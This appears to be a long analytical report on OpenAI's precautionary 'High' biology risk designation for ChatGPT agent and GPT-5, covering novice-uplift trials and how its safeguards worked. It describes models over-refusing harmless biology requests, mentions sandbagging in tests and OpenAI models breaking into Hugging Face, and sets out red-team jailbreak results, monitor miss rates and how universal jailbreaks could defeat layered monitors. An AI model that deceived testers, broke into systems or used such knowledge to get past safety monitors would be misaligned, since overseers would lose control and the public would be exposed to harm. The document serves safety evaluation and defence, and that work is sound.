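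Ten people without science backgrounds answered the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may partly explain their lower scores.

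The 4.16 ratio may be large partly because beginners tend to start with low scores when questions have several right answers. Part of the gain also repeats earlier benchmark results, since the question sets include the four SecureBio tests on which o3 had already done well by itself, and a novice who copies the model's answer gets the model's score. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that participants sometimes overruled good answers or failed to ask for them.

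Even so, the experiment shows that beginners can get much specialist knowledge from these models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. OpenAI's participants may have gained less because they asked openly about weapons agents, had less time, or used only one model. Their unaided scores of around 40% also suggest that ordinary web searches already earned them much of the available credit. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

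Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier trials in which Anthropic, another AI developer, measured how much its Claude models helped novices with tasks related to acquiring bioweapons. The novices made notable gains, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues note that previous studies of this kind were very small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

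### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could carry out hands-on biology work, which written answers can't show. The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the second group, including automatic summaries in search engines.

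All participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were harmless versions of steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

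The preregistered main measure was success at all three central tasks: cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

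The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual success rate without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the models had raised the success rate from roughly 7% to 12%, the researchers would probably have missed the increase.

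Results on individual tasks suggest some benefit. In cell growth, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). This comparison is less secure because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. The group with models also succeeded at cell growth about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of this group reached the step.

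Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks. It estimated that a novice with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main measure. It is still more informative, because it includes partial successes that the main measure leaves out. It suggests that a very large gain per task is unlikely.

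The models' mistakes help explain why the gain was modest. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Beginners may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show careful technique.

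Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% never uploaded an image, although several tasks depended on judging what something looked like. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

### How closely the trial matches the threshold

In some ways the laboratory trial is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than any of the written tests. Its participants broadly fit the company's definition of a novice, and people using the internet without AI are a reasonable stand-in for the 2021 baseline. The models ran without safety classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Hong and colleagues do not describe the models as helpful-only versions, so some may still have had refusal training. However, the tasks were harmless, which would make refusals less likely.

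The models were mostly those available just before the two releases. Participants started with o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and other GPT-4-series models from OpenAI, along with Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the text, and the published results do not separate GPT-5 from the rest. The trial is a reasonable indirect guide to gpt-5-thinking, which SecureBio found similar to o3. It is a weaker guide to the agent, whose main advantage was in searching the literature.

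The researchers also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and let people attempt the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. This made the work easier for both groups. A model might help more or less with the missing steps than with those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since people may get better at using models and developers may add tools that automate laboratory work.

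In the study's statistical model, access to AI models multiplied novices' success rate on the three central tasks together by an estimated 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Given the 6.6% success rate without AI models, this would mean about nine successes per hundred novices instead of seven. OpenAI's policy leaves open whether two extra successes per hundred would count as "meaningful" help.

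## Why OpenAI chose High without definitive evidence

When OpenAI made the two designations, nobody had published a laboratory trial of novices. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking beat specialists on some kinds of question and trailed them on others. The company had to decide how to treat models that might or might not be High, and it explained its decision differently in July and in August.

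### Two different reasons

OpenAI announces the precaution in almost the same words in the introductions to the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 system cards. Its reasons differ between the two, and it gives them much later, in the sections on biological capability.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI points to an "incremental improvement" over earlier models that were already on the cusp of High. It argues that recent gains may look minor individually but can together carry a model across the threshold. OpenAI does not claim that the agent had crossed it, but the argument supports turning on safeguards at launch only if the agent might already have done so.

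OpenAI writes that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High capability. It treats the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates, which might be more capable. This reason mainly concerns models that OpenAI had not released. "Primarily" implies other reasons, but OpenAI doesn't name them.

The test results may explain the change. In July, OpenAI could cite SecureBio's finding that the agent was better than o3 at tasks that required searching the literature. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking about level with o3, so OpenAI had no new gain to add to the earlier ones.

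New evidence would also affect the two reasons differently. If a large trial in September 2025 had shown that novices gained almost nothing from either model, OpenAI would have lost its reason for the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. It could still have justified those on gpt-5-thinking, because the next update might have been more capable.

The readiness reason is hard to disprove because a company could give it for any model below the threshold, and OpenAI does not say how close a model has to be. It also does not say what its staff would learn by running the safeguards early. Plausibly, they would learn from a live product how many ordinary users the filters block and how much work the account reviews create, both of which OpenAI would want to know before it depended on the system.

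### What the framework allows

Section 3.3 of the Preparedness Framework, on how SAG decides whether a model has reached a threshold, neither provides for a precautionary designation nor forbids one. SAG may conclude that a model is not High on the condition that the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds, the scores set in advance as warning signs. It is hard to tell whether the 2025 models met this condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, notes that the policy gives no details of the capability tests. If the human baseline in virology was an indicative threshold, both models had exceeded it. For the agent, OpenAI had already done much of the deeper research that SAG might have requested, including the expert sessions and SecureBio's tests.

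Even without definitive evidence, SAG could have found that the models had crossed the threshold, because OpenAI asks for "holistic judgment" and sets no standard of proof. OpenAI instead said that it would "treat" the models as High. This could mean that it found them to be High based on incomplete evidence, in which case the policy forbids release until the safeguards are good enough. Or it could mean that OpenAI took a voluntary step, which it could reverse without breaking its own rules.

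The agent's card fits the binding interpretation somewhat better, because OpenAI cites a SAG recommendation to treat the release as High and a SAG finding that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking remained on the cusp of High capability seems to fit a voluntary step better, similar to its promise to start work on safeguards before a formal finding.

If a model may be deliberately holding back in tests (sandbagging), OpenAI's policy suggests using "a conservative upper bound" on its results. OpenAI did not extend that approach to ordinary measurement error.

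A gap in the policy also strengthens the readiness reason. OpenAI's list of releases that need assessment includes incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Several modest updates to gpt-5-thinking could each fall short of that description but add up to a large change. If OpenAI treats the first version as High, later versions can inherit its safeguards and the gap matters less. OpenAI doesn't make this argument.

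### The argument for precaution

OpenAI never sets out the whole case for precaution in one place, but it depends on three premises.

The first premise is that the measurements are uncertain. The written scores are lower bounds and provide little direct evidence about novices, so a low score does not show that a model is safely below High. The evidence for this premise is strong, since even the 2026 laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

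The second premise is that wrongly treating a model as safe is worse than wrongly treating it as High. People could die from the first mistake, while the second leads OpenAI to spend money on safeguards and block some legitimate questions. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, making this argument. Barak accepted that the company couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections.

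A simple calculation shows why the company would not need to be confident that a model was High. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *L* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If *L* is 100 times *C*, a probability above 1% is enough.

With a large enough *L*, this reasoning would justify the same safeguards on almost any chatbot. Besides the size of the worst disaster, *L* depends on how likely someone is to attempt an attack, how much the model would improve their chances, and how often the safeguards would stop them. Nobody has good figures for these three factors. OpenAI therefore needs some independent reason to think that a particular model has a realistic chance of being High, and "on the cusp" provides one.

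The third premise is that small improvements accumulate. In an invented example, a test has a danger threshold of 50 points and each score has a margin of error of ±3.5 points, so the margin on the difference between two models' scores is about 5 points (3.5 × √2). Four updates each add 2 points, and for simplicity the measured scores equal the true ones.

| Model | Score | Gain over previous model | Gain over first model |
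|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 45 | +2 | +2 |
| Update 2 | 47 | +2 | +4 |
| Update 3 | 49 | +2 | +6 |
| Update 4 | 51 | +2 | +8 |

A tester who compared each model only with the one before it would never find a clear improvement, even though update 4 is over the threshold. Update 4's margin of error runs from 47.5 to 54.5, which includes the threshold, so the tester would still have no definitive evidence that the model had crossed it. OpenAI describes this situation in the ChatGPT agent system card.

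Testers could also compare every model with the original. In the example, this would show a clear gain at update 3, one release before the crossing. OpenAI mostly compared the 2025 models with o3, their immediate predecessor. A fixed, older reference model would have made slow progress easier to see, but it could not have settled whether a model near the line had crossed it.

The gains also have to be real, because if ability stayed flat, measured scores would rise and fall with no overall increase. There was little evidence of steady progress in biology during these months. The agent's clearest advantage over o3 came from ten literature questions, and gpt-5-thinking had no overall advantage. OpenAI may have been considering a longer series of models, but it gives no figures for the sequence of gains its argument depends on.

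### The problem of o3

The same three premises seem to apply to o3, which OpenAI placed below High in April 2025. This strengthens AI Lab Watch's complaint that the company never explained why.

OpenAI can partly justify treating ChatGPT agent differently from o3, because the agent was better at finding and combining obscure sources. It has no such justification for gpt-5-thinking. If the concern was that a novice might already get dangerous help, it applied equally to o3.

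Readiness is a better answer to the objection. OpenAI expected to keep updating gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3, so the two models could call for different preparations even if they were equally capable. But this defence works only if the designation is little indication of what gpt-5-thinking could do at launch, and in that case OpenAI can't also describe the designation as a response to a current danger.

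OpenAI still lists o3 among its "live models" in the GPT-5 card. Early versions of the new safeguards had been running on o3 since at least June, which makes the inconsistency smaller in practice but does not explain why o3 was labelled differently.

The High label also mattered for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in the same week as GPT-5. Anyone can download its weights, so OpenAI cannot recall it. In OpenAI's worst-case study, Wallace and colleagues had trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, and they were somewhat reassured that it fell short of o3, which they described as below High. OpenAI was using o3 as a reference point below the threshold while treating gpt-5-thinking, a model of similar ability, as High. These positions are compatible if gpt-5-thinking was also below the threshold and OpenAI was only preparing for its successors. But the argument that missing a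 real danger is worse than taking an unneeded precaution is stronger for a release that nobody can undo. The worst-case study was one way OpenAI took that into account.

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI began applying the High label once it had safeguards ready. The timing fits, since the company announced in June that it was preparing for High models and released one a month later. But the timing would also fit if OpenAI had correctly foreseen more capable models and prepared for them, and its published reasons do not establish which explanation is correct.

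### Praise and press coverage

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the decision. In an article for NTI, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran recommends that other developers copy OpenAI's willingness to act without definitive evidence, and praises the system card's detail and the use of outside testers.

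Teran accurately describes the designation as a belief that there was a risk. Her praise also rests on the sound general point that a developer that waited for proof might get it from an actual attack. She does not discuss o3, so she does not answer the charge of inconsistency. She also leaves open how well the safeguards would work and how OpenAI would give qualified researchers the access they needed.

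Some news coverage made the finding sound firmer. According to the headline of Nolan's article in Fortune, the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". Near the top, Nolan explains the High label by saying that the model can give novices meaningful assistance and enable them to create known threats. That is the definition of High, but OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent met it. Nolan gives the correct account further down, including Barak's uncertainty and OpenAI's caveat, but a reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have missed it.

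Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is more careful in its first sentence than in its headline, saying only that the model "might" raise the risk. It then quotes OpenAI on the possibility that the agent could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", but omits OpenAI's statement, in the same sentence of the system card, that it has no definitive evidence of this. It also gives designing a virus as an example of the harm, although High concerns known threats and OpenAI covers new ones under Critical.

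OpenAI shares the blame for the confusion. "High capability" sounds like a measurement, but the company used it for models it had not shown to have that capability. A label such as "High safeguards" would have described the decision better. Barak also wrote, in the post Nolan quoted, that "the risk is very real".

### The cost to researchers

The precaution limited the help legitimate biologists could get from ChatGPT agent. OpenAI trained it never to give detailed, actionable help on what the company calls high-risk dual-use biology. The category covers meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing or stabilising any self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this includes work on vaccines and treatments. A vaccine researcher whose virus cultures kept failing could therefore get only a general answer from ChatGPT agent.

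OpenAI tuned the filters to miss as little dangerous material as possible, accepting that they would block some safe material. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitor that classified biology conversations had a precision of 0.647, which means that about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were false alarms. The share of false alarms in ordinary use could be lower, because most questions are easier to classify, or higher, because dangerous requests are rare. Red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed to refuse harmless requests.

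OpenAI knowingly accepted these errors. It thought the policy was more likely to lead to too many refusals than too few. To address this, it planned a trusted access programme that would give approved customers detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking weapons requests. OpenAI was still building the programme when it released ChatGPT agent.

Later products show how much difference such access can make. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind, a line of biology models that OpenAI introduced in April 2026 for approved organisations. GPT-Rosalind-6, released that October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. It refused 9.4% of one set of questions about biological risk, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. To get access, an organisation must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences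 and control who uses the model. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a related scheme, announced in May 2026, for trusted developers working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness.

These schemes lower *C* in the calculation above for organisations that qualify. Everyone else keeps the stricter model. *C* includes deaths as well as inconvenience, because slower research can delay a treatment, for example. It would have to be very large to outweigh a realistic chance of a mass-casualty attack, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of either.

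### What happened to the designation in biology

OpenAI's argument for being prepared included a forecast that later models might be more capable. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in biology, as it had its other recent models. By the autumn, OpenAI was giving firmer reasons for the designation.

According to Infobae, OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 at High because the model passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. On the biological risk questions, its most common answer over 32 attempts was right 78.3% of the time, just short of the 80% threshold. The score rose to 85.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. The model therefore passed this test only on the assumption that it knew the answer to every question it refused. OpenAI also cautioned that the tests measure particular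 skills and do not fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm.

Even so, this is the kind of evidence section 3.3 describes. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, biorisk knowledge and virology troubleshooting, the same kinds of test the company used in 2025. The GPT-5 card gave an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, but OpenAI did not base either 2025 designation on a model passing such thresholds.

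OpenAI's wording also changed. In August 2025 it had only treated gpt-5-thinking as High, but *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models OpenAI released in November 2026, quotes the company as having "determined" that both models "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests for High biological capability from those for Critical, so the company was by then examining the next threshold too.

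The wording became firmer without a sudden jump in ability. The commentary describes slightly lower results than before on the High-level tests and small net progress on the Critical-level ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. This is consistent with OpenAI's argument about gradual progress, since the precautionary designation had become a finding about fifteen months after GPT-5, although no single release had obviously crossed the threshold.

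The forecast was therefore right about the direction, but this does not show that August 2025 was the right time to act, since OpenAI might have been able to wait months longer. Better evidence for readiness would be a case where an established process caught a problem that a hurried one would have missed.

SecureBio describes a similar case, in which it tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biological filters turned off and found that the model rarely refused requests about evading screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the release. OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change repaired a second layer of protection. This supports the readiness reason only modestly, because SecureBio was already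 testing OpenAI's models before the company designated any of them High.

### The same precaution in cybersecurity

OpenAI later took the same approach to cybersecurity risk. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that coming releases of Codex, its programming tool, would reach High in cybersecurity for the first time (The Decoder, *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*). When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it again described the designation as a precaution. Altman's announcement had sounded more certain than the system card, much as the headlines had in July 2025.

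Six months later, OpenAI applied the idea to the Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as the approach OpenAI had taken to biology in 2025. The assessment was preliminary. While it ran more tests, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

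The phrase "cannot rule out" gives a clearer reason for precaution than "no definitive evidence" does. A lack of definitive evidence is compatible with almost any level of risk, including one too low to act on. A company that says it cannot rule out a capability is at least saying that its tests failed to exclude it.

OpenAI also resolved the question about Astra quickly, after 25 days. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI reported that it had gathered more evidence and now believed the model met the Critical threshold. For ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI set no date for replacing the precaution with a finding either way and did not say what evidence would allow it to lift the designation.

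By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which it had promised to review at least once a year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, links the company's new safety measures to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face* adds that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dated largely from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so precaution had become a burden on OpenAI as well as on its users.

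OpenAI has also written a companion policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. In it, the company says it will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version, which sets no standard of evidence for a precautionary designation and no procedure for ending one.

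## How the safeguards worked and how they were tested

The High designation affected users of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 mainly through the safeguards that came with it, and OpenAI's argument for releasing the products also depended on those safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a similar shift to relying on safeguards at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Until about May 2025, these companies had said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By late August, all four companies accepted that their best models might have dangerous capabilities in biology, so they had to show that people could not misuse them.

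### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI began with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the product and where its help would matter. Working with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, the company identified two main routes to harm, both starting with a person who intends harm rather than a model that deceives its users. In the first, which the High threshold describes, a novice gets help to acquire or create a known biological threat and use it. In the second, an expert gets help to create, modify and deploy a known threat. The High threshold does not cover experts, but OpenAI also put safeguards against this route in place before launch.

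OpenAI then mapped the stages an attacker using a known respiratory virus might go through. It called a step critical if several kinds of attacker would face it, failing at it would stop or greatly delay them, and AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI concluded from this that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which it calls persistent probing.

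Much of the safety argument depends on that conclusion. If it is right, one leaked answer does limited damage and the company has time to notice the person asking. The conclusion seems more likely to hold for novices than for experts, since someone who already has most of the skills might need only a few answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort.

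The company also sorted biological content into three categories. Biological weaponization covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as help evading the checks on DNA orders. High-risk dual-use biology covers meaningful help with self-replicating biological agents, and this category limited vaccine researchers' use of ChatGPT agent. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

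Teran compares the categories to red, yellow and green traffic lights. OpenAI's filters check individual answers, and its account reviews cover what a user has been doing, so Teran is mistaken when she writes that OpenAI looked for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

### One request, layer by layer

The first layer of protection is the model's training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all weaponization requests and to keep its answers on dual-use topics general. A user who asks for detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus should therefore get either a refusal or a textbook-level explanation.

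Two monitoring models check the conversation in case the training fails. A fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which of the three categories it belongs to and whether the user may see it. In each turn, the monitors check the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. They could stop the virus request before the agent starts work, while it is searching, or just before the answer appears.

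In the next layer, OpenAI scans conversations for breaches of its rules, and automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, decide whether to ban the user's account. The company also tries to detect banned people who return under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

Finally, OpenAI repairs weaknesses that it finds after release. It is particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. A rapid remediation team looks for them in social media posts, production traffic and reports from a bug bounty programme, which rewards selected researchers for finding faults. The researchers must use a single method to get through a series of steps, so one lucky answer is not enough. The team then checks that the jailbreak works, finds out why the filters missed it, and patches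 the system or asks for the model to be retrained.

OpenAI had tried earlier versions of these layers on o3 and other models. In its June post on biology, it reported that this experience had significantly improved the technical systems and helped it fix problems in human review.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI changed the first layer for GPT-5. It had trained o3 to comply or refuse depending largely on whether a request seemed acceptable. This works for openly malicious requests but less well when the user's purpose is unclear, as it often is in biology. A student and an attacker may ask the same question, and a model that guesses wrongly either refuses the student or gives the attacker full instructions.

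With safe-completions, OpenAI trains the model to judge whether its answer would be safe, whatever the user's apparent purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the method, describes two stages. The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their seriousness, so a slightly too detailed answer receives a smaller penalty than a complete recipe. The model can also be rewarded for indirect help, such as explaining the general principle or suggesting a safer alternative. OpenAI still trained gpt-5-thinking to refuse every weaponization request, so in biology the new method mainly affects dual-use questions.

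Other researchers have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites evidence that refusal training can be shallow and brittle and describes several methods that teach models to give reasons and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and something constructive.

OpenAI had people with doctorates, or studying for them, try to get harmful material about biological weapons from both gpt-5-thinking and o3. These testers judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 53.2% to 66.9%. In a second exercise, red teamers tried to get the most complete answers they could to ten sets of questions. The two models' scores were fairly similar, although o3's answers often revealed slightly more. These results suggest a modest improvement, but they do not show how much of it came from safe-completions, because the models also differed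 in other ways.

OpenAI also planned to extend the trusted access programme it was building for vetted users of ChatGPT agent to gpt-5-thinking. This would add a risk, because the system's safety would then depend partly on how well the approved organisations controlled access. OpenAI considered this risk minimal because of its vetting.

### What changed when developers got access

ChatGPT agent was available only as an OpenAI product. OpenAI also released GPT-5 through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own software, making gpt-5-thinking the first API model it treated as High in biology. Enforcement is harder through the API because thousands of people may use one developer's app, and OpenAI sees only the developer's account. If dangerous requests come from that account, OpenAI may not know whether the developer or a customer is responsible.

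OpenAI added a field called "safety_identifier", in which a developer can give each end user a separate label, so that OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the whole app. The field was optional at first. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the developer use the field, and it might withdraw access from developers who declined. It could also require identity or payment details before giving access to the model.

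The monitoring can also work differently in the API. OpenAI may hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitors have cleared them. In other cases it may run the monitors while the model is still writing and interrupt the answer if they detect a problem, so some of the text might reach the user first. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep the model's answers. It still screens those answers for biological and chemical danger, but human reviewers would have less to review afterward.

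OpenAI says the two monitoring models cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including the pro setting, and to gpt-5-thinking-mini. It does not say the same about gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest reasoning model, which was available only through the API.

### How often each layer failed

OpenAI tested the first layer with two sets of prompts. One came from red teamers with biosafety-related doctorates who were trying to extract forbidden information. The other resembled production traffic, filtered to consist mainly of dual-use and weaponization questions. The table shows the share of safe answers before any monitor intervened.

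| Prompts | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-team prompts | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
| Difficult prompts resembling production traffic | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

The agent gave an unsafe answer to about 12% of the expert prompts, and gpt-5-thinking did so for about 8%. On the second set of prompts, gpt-5-thinking did slightly worse than the agent. Both did much better against ready-made jailbreaks in other areas, such as violence and non-violent crime, where gpt-5-thinking was safe at least 99.5% of the time. Results on ready-made jailbreaks are evidently a poor guide to how often a specialist can get unsafe answers from a model.

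OpenAI reports each monitor's recall, the share of relevant content that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant. The topic classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. The reasoning monitor had a precision of 0.647 and a recall of 0.838, so it missed about one in six of the dangerous items in its test.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often dangerous material would get through. To block an unsafe answer, the classifier must recognise it as biology and the reasoning monitor must recognise it as dangerous. If the two fail independently, they block

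0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

of unsafe answers and miss about 0.196. If the model's own failures are also independent of theirs, the share of expert prompts that lead to an unsafe answer reaching the user is

ChatGPT agent: (1 − 0.879) × 0.196 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

gpt-5-thinking: (1 − 0.921) × 0.196 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%.

At a 2.4% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts. During those attempts, the monitors would block about four unsafe answers for each one they missed. The monitors alone would therefore not stop a patient attacker, but they would give OpenAI several chances to notice one.

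The layers probably tend to fail on the same requests. A request whose purpose is hard to recognise may get past both the model and the monitors. OpenAI also used the same three content categories to train the model and build the monitors, so a gap in the categories could weaken every layer. The published figures are consistent with the monitors catching all of the model's unsafe answers or none of them. If they caught none, the overall failure rates would be 12.1% and 7.9%.

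The test sets also differ. OpenAI measured the classifier on a sample representing ordinary traffic, labelled by a model. It measured the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that biologists labelled. The monitor probably does better than 0.838 on blatant material, and the classifier may do worse than 0.960 against people trying to fool it. Because these errors are in opposite directions, it is unclear whether 2.4% and 1.5% are too high or too low.

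An average over many prompts is also a poor measure of the risk from universal jailbreaks. If 98 out of 100 methods fail but an attacker finds one of the two that work, the attacker can reuse it for later questions and could succeed almost every time until OpenAI bans the account or fixes the flaw.

OpenAI did not retest the monitors for GPT-5, because it used the same monitoring models as for ChatGPT agent. But the content they had to classify may have changed. Safe-completion training encourages partial answers to dual-use questions, which can fall near the line between high-risk and low-risk biology and so be difficult to classify. The red-teaming of GPT-5 provided some indirect evidence about the monitors.

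### Outside attempts to break ChatGPT agent

OpenAI noted in June that most people who are good at breaking models can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and that most biologists have little experience of breaking models. Good tests of biological safeguards need both skills, so the company paired people from the two groups for the most sophisticated tests.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 red teamers who had biosafety-related doctorates and had tested its models before. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth a second look. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either patched the fault or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it does not say how many submissions it resolved each way.

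FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let an attack past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way. It also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

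The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards over four rounds, starting with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI patched the system between rounds. UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before it published the system card, but UK AISI had not yet tested the updated system. UK AISI had an advantage over real attackers because OpenAI let it see the monitors' written reasoning and the content policy. Even so, seven is a lot, because the safeguards depend mainly on preventing universal attacks.

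### Outside attempts to break GPT-5

The GPT-5 tests were larger. In one, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to look for jailbreaks through the API over ten days. They reported 46 in about 380 hours of work, or one every 8.2 hours. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged only three specific enough to be practically useful to someone developing a weapon. According to OpenAI, the monitor that checks the model's answers would have blocked all three.

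Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to break AI models, collected 277 successful jailbreaks from 28,367 attempts, a success rate of 0.98%. This rate depends on who took part, since many failed attempts by beginners could hide a few people who succeeded often. OpenAI sorted the successes into six groups and examined ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading mistakes, so it missed no real cases. If those 58 cases were a random sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. The results still suggest that the monitor catches a larger share of typical jailbreaks than of hard examples, where its recall was 0.838. Contestants who tried to jailbreak the system were blocked every four messages on average.

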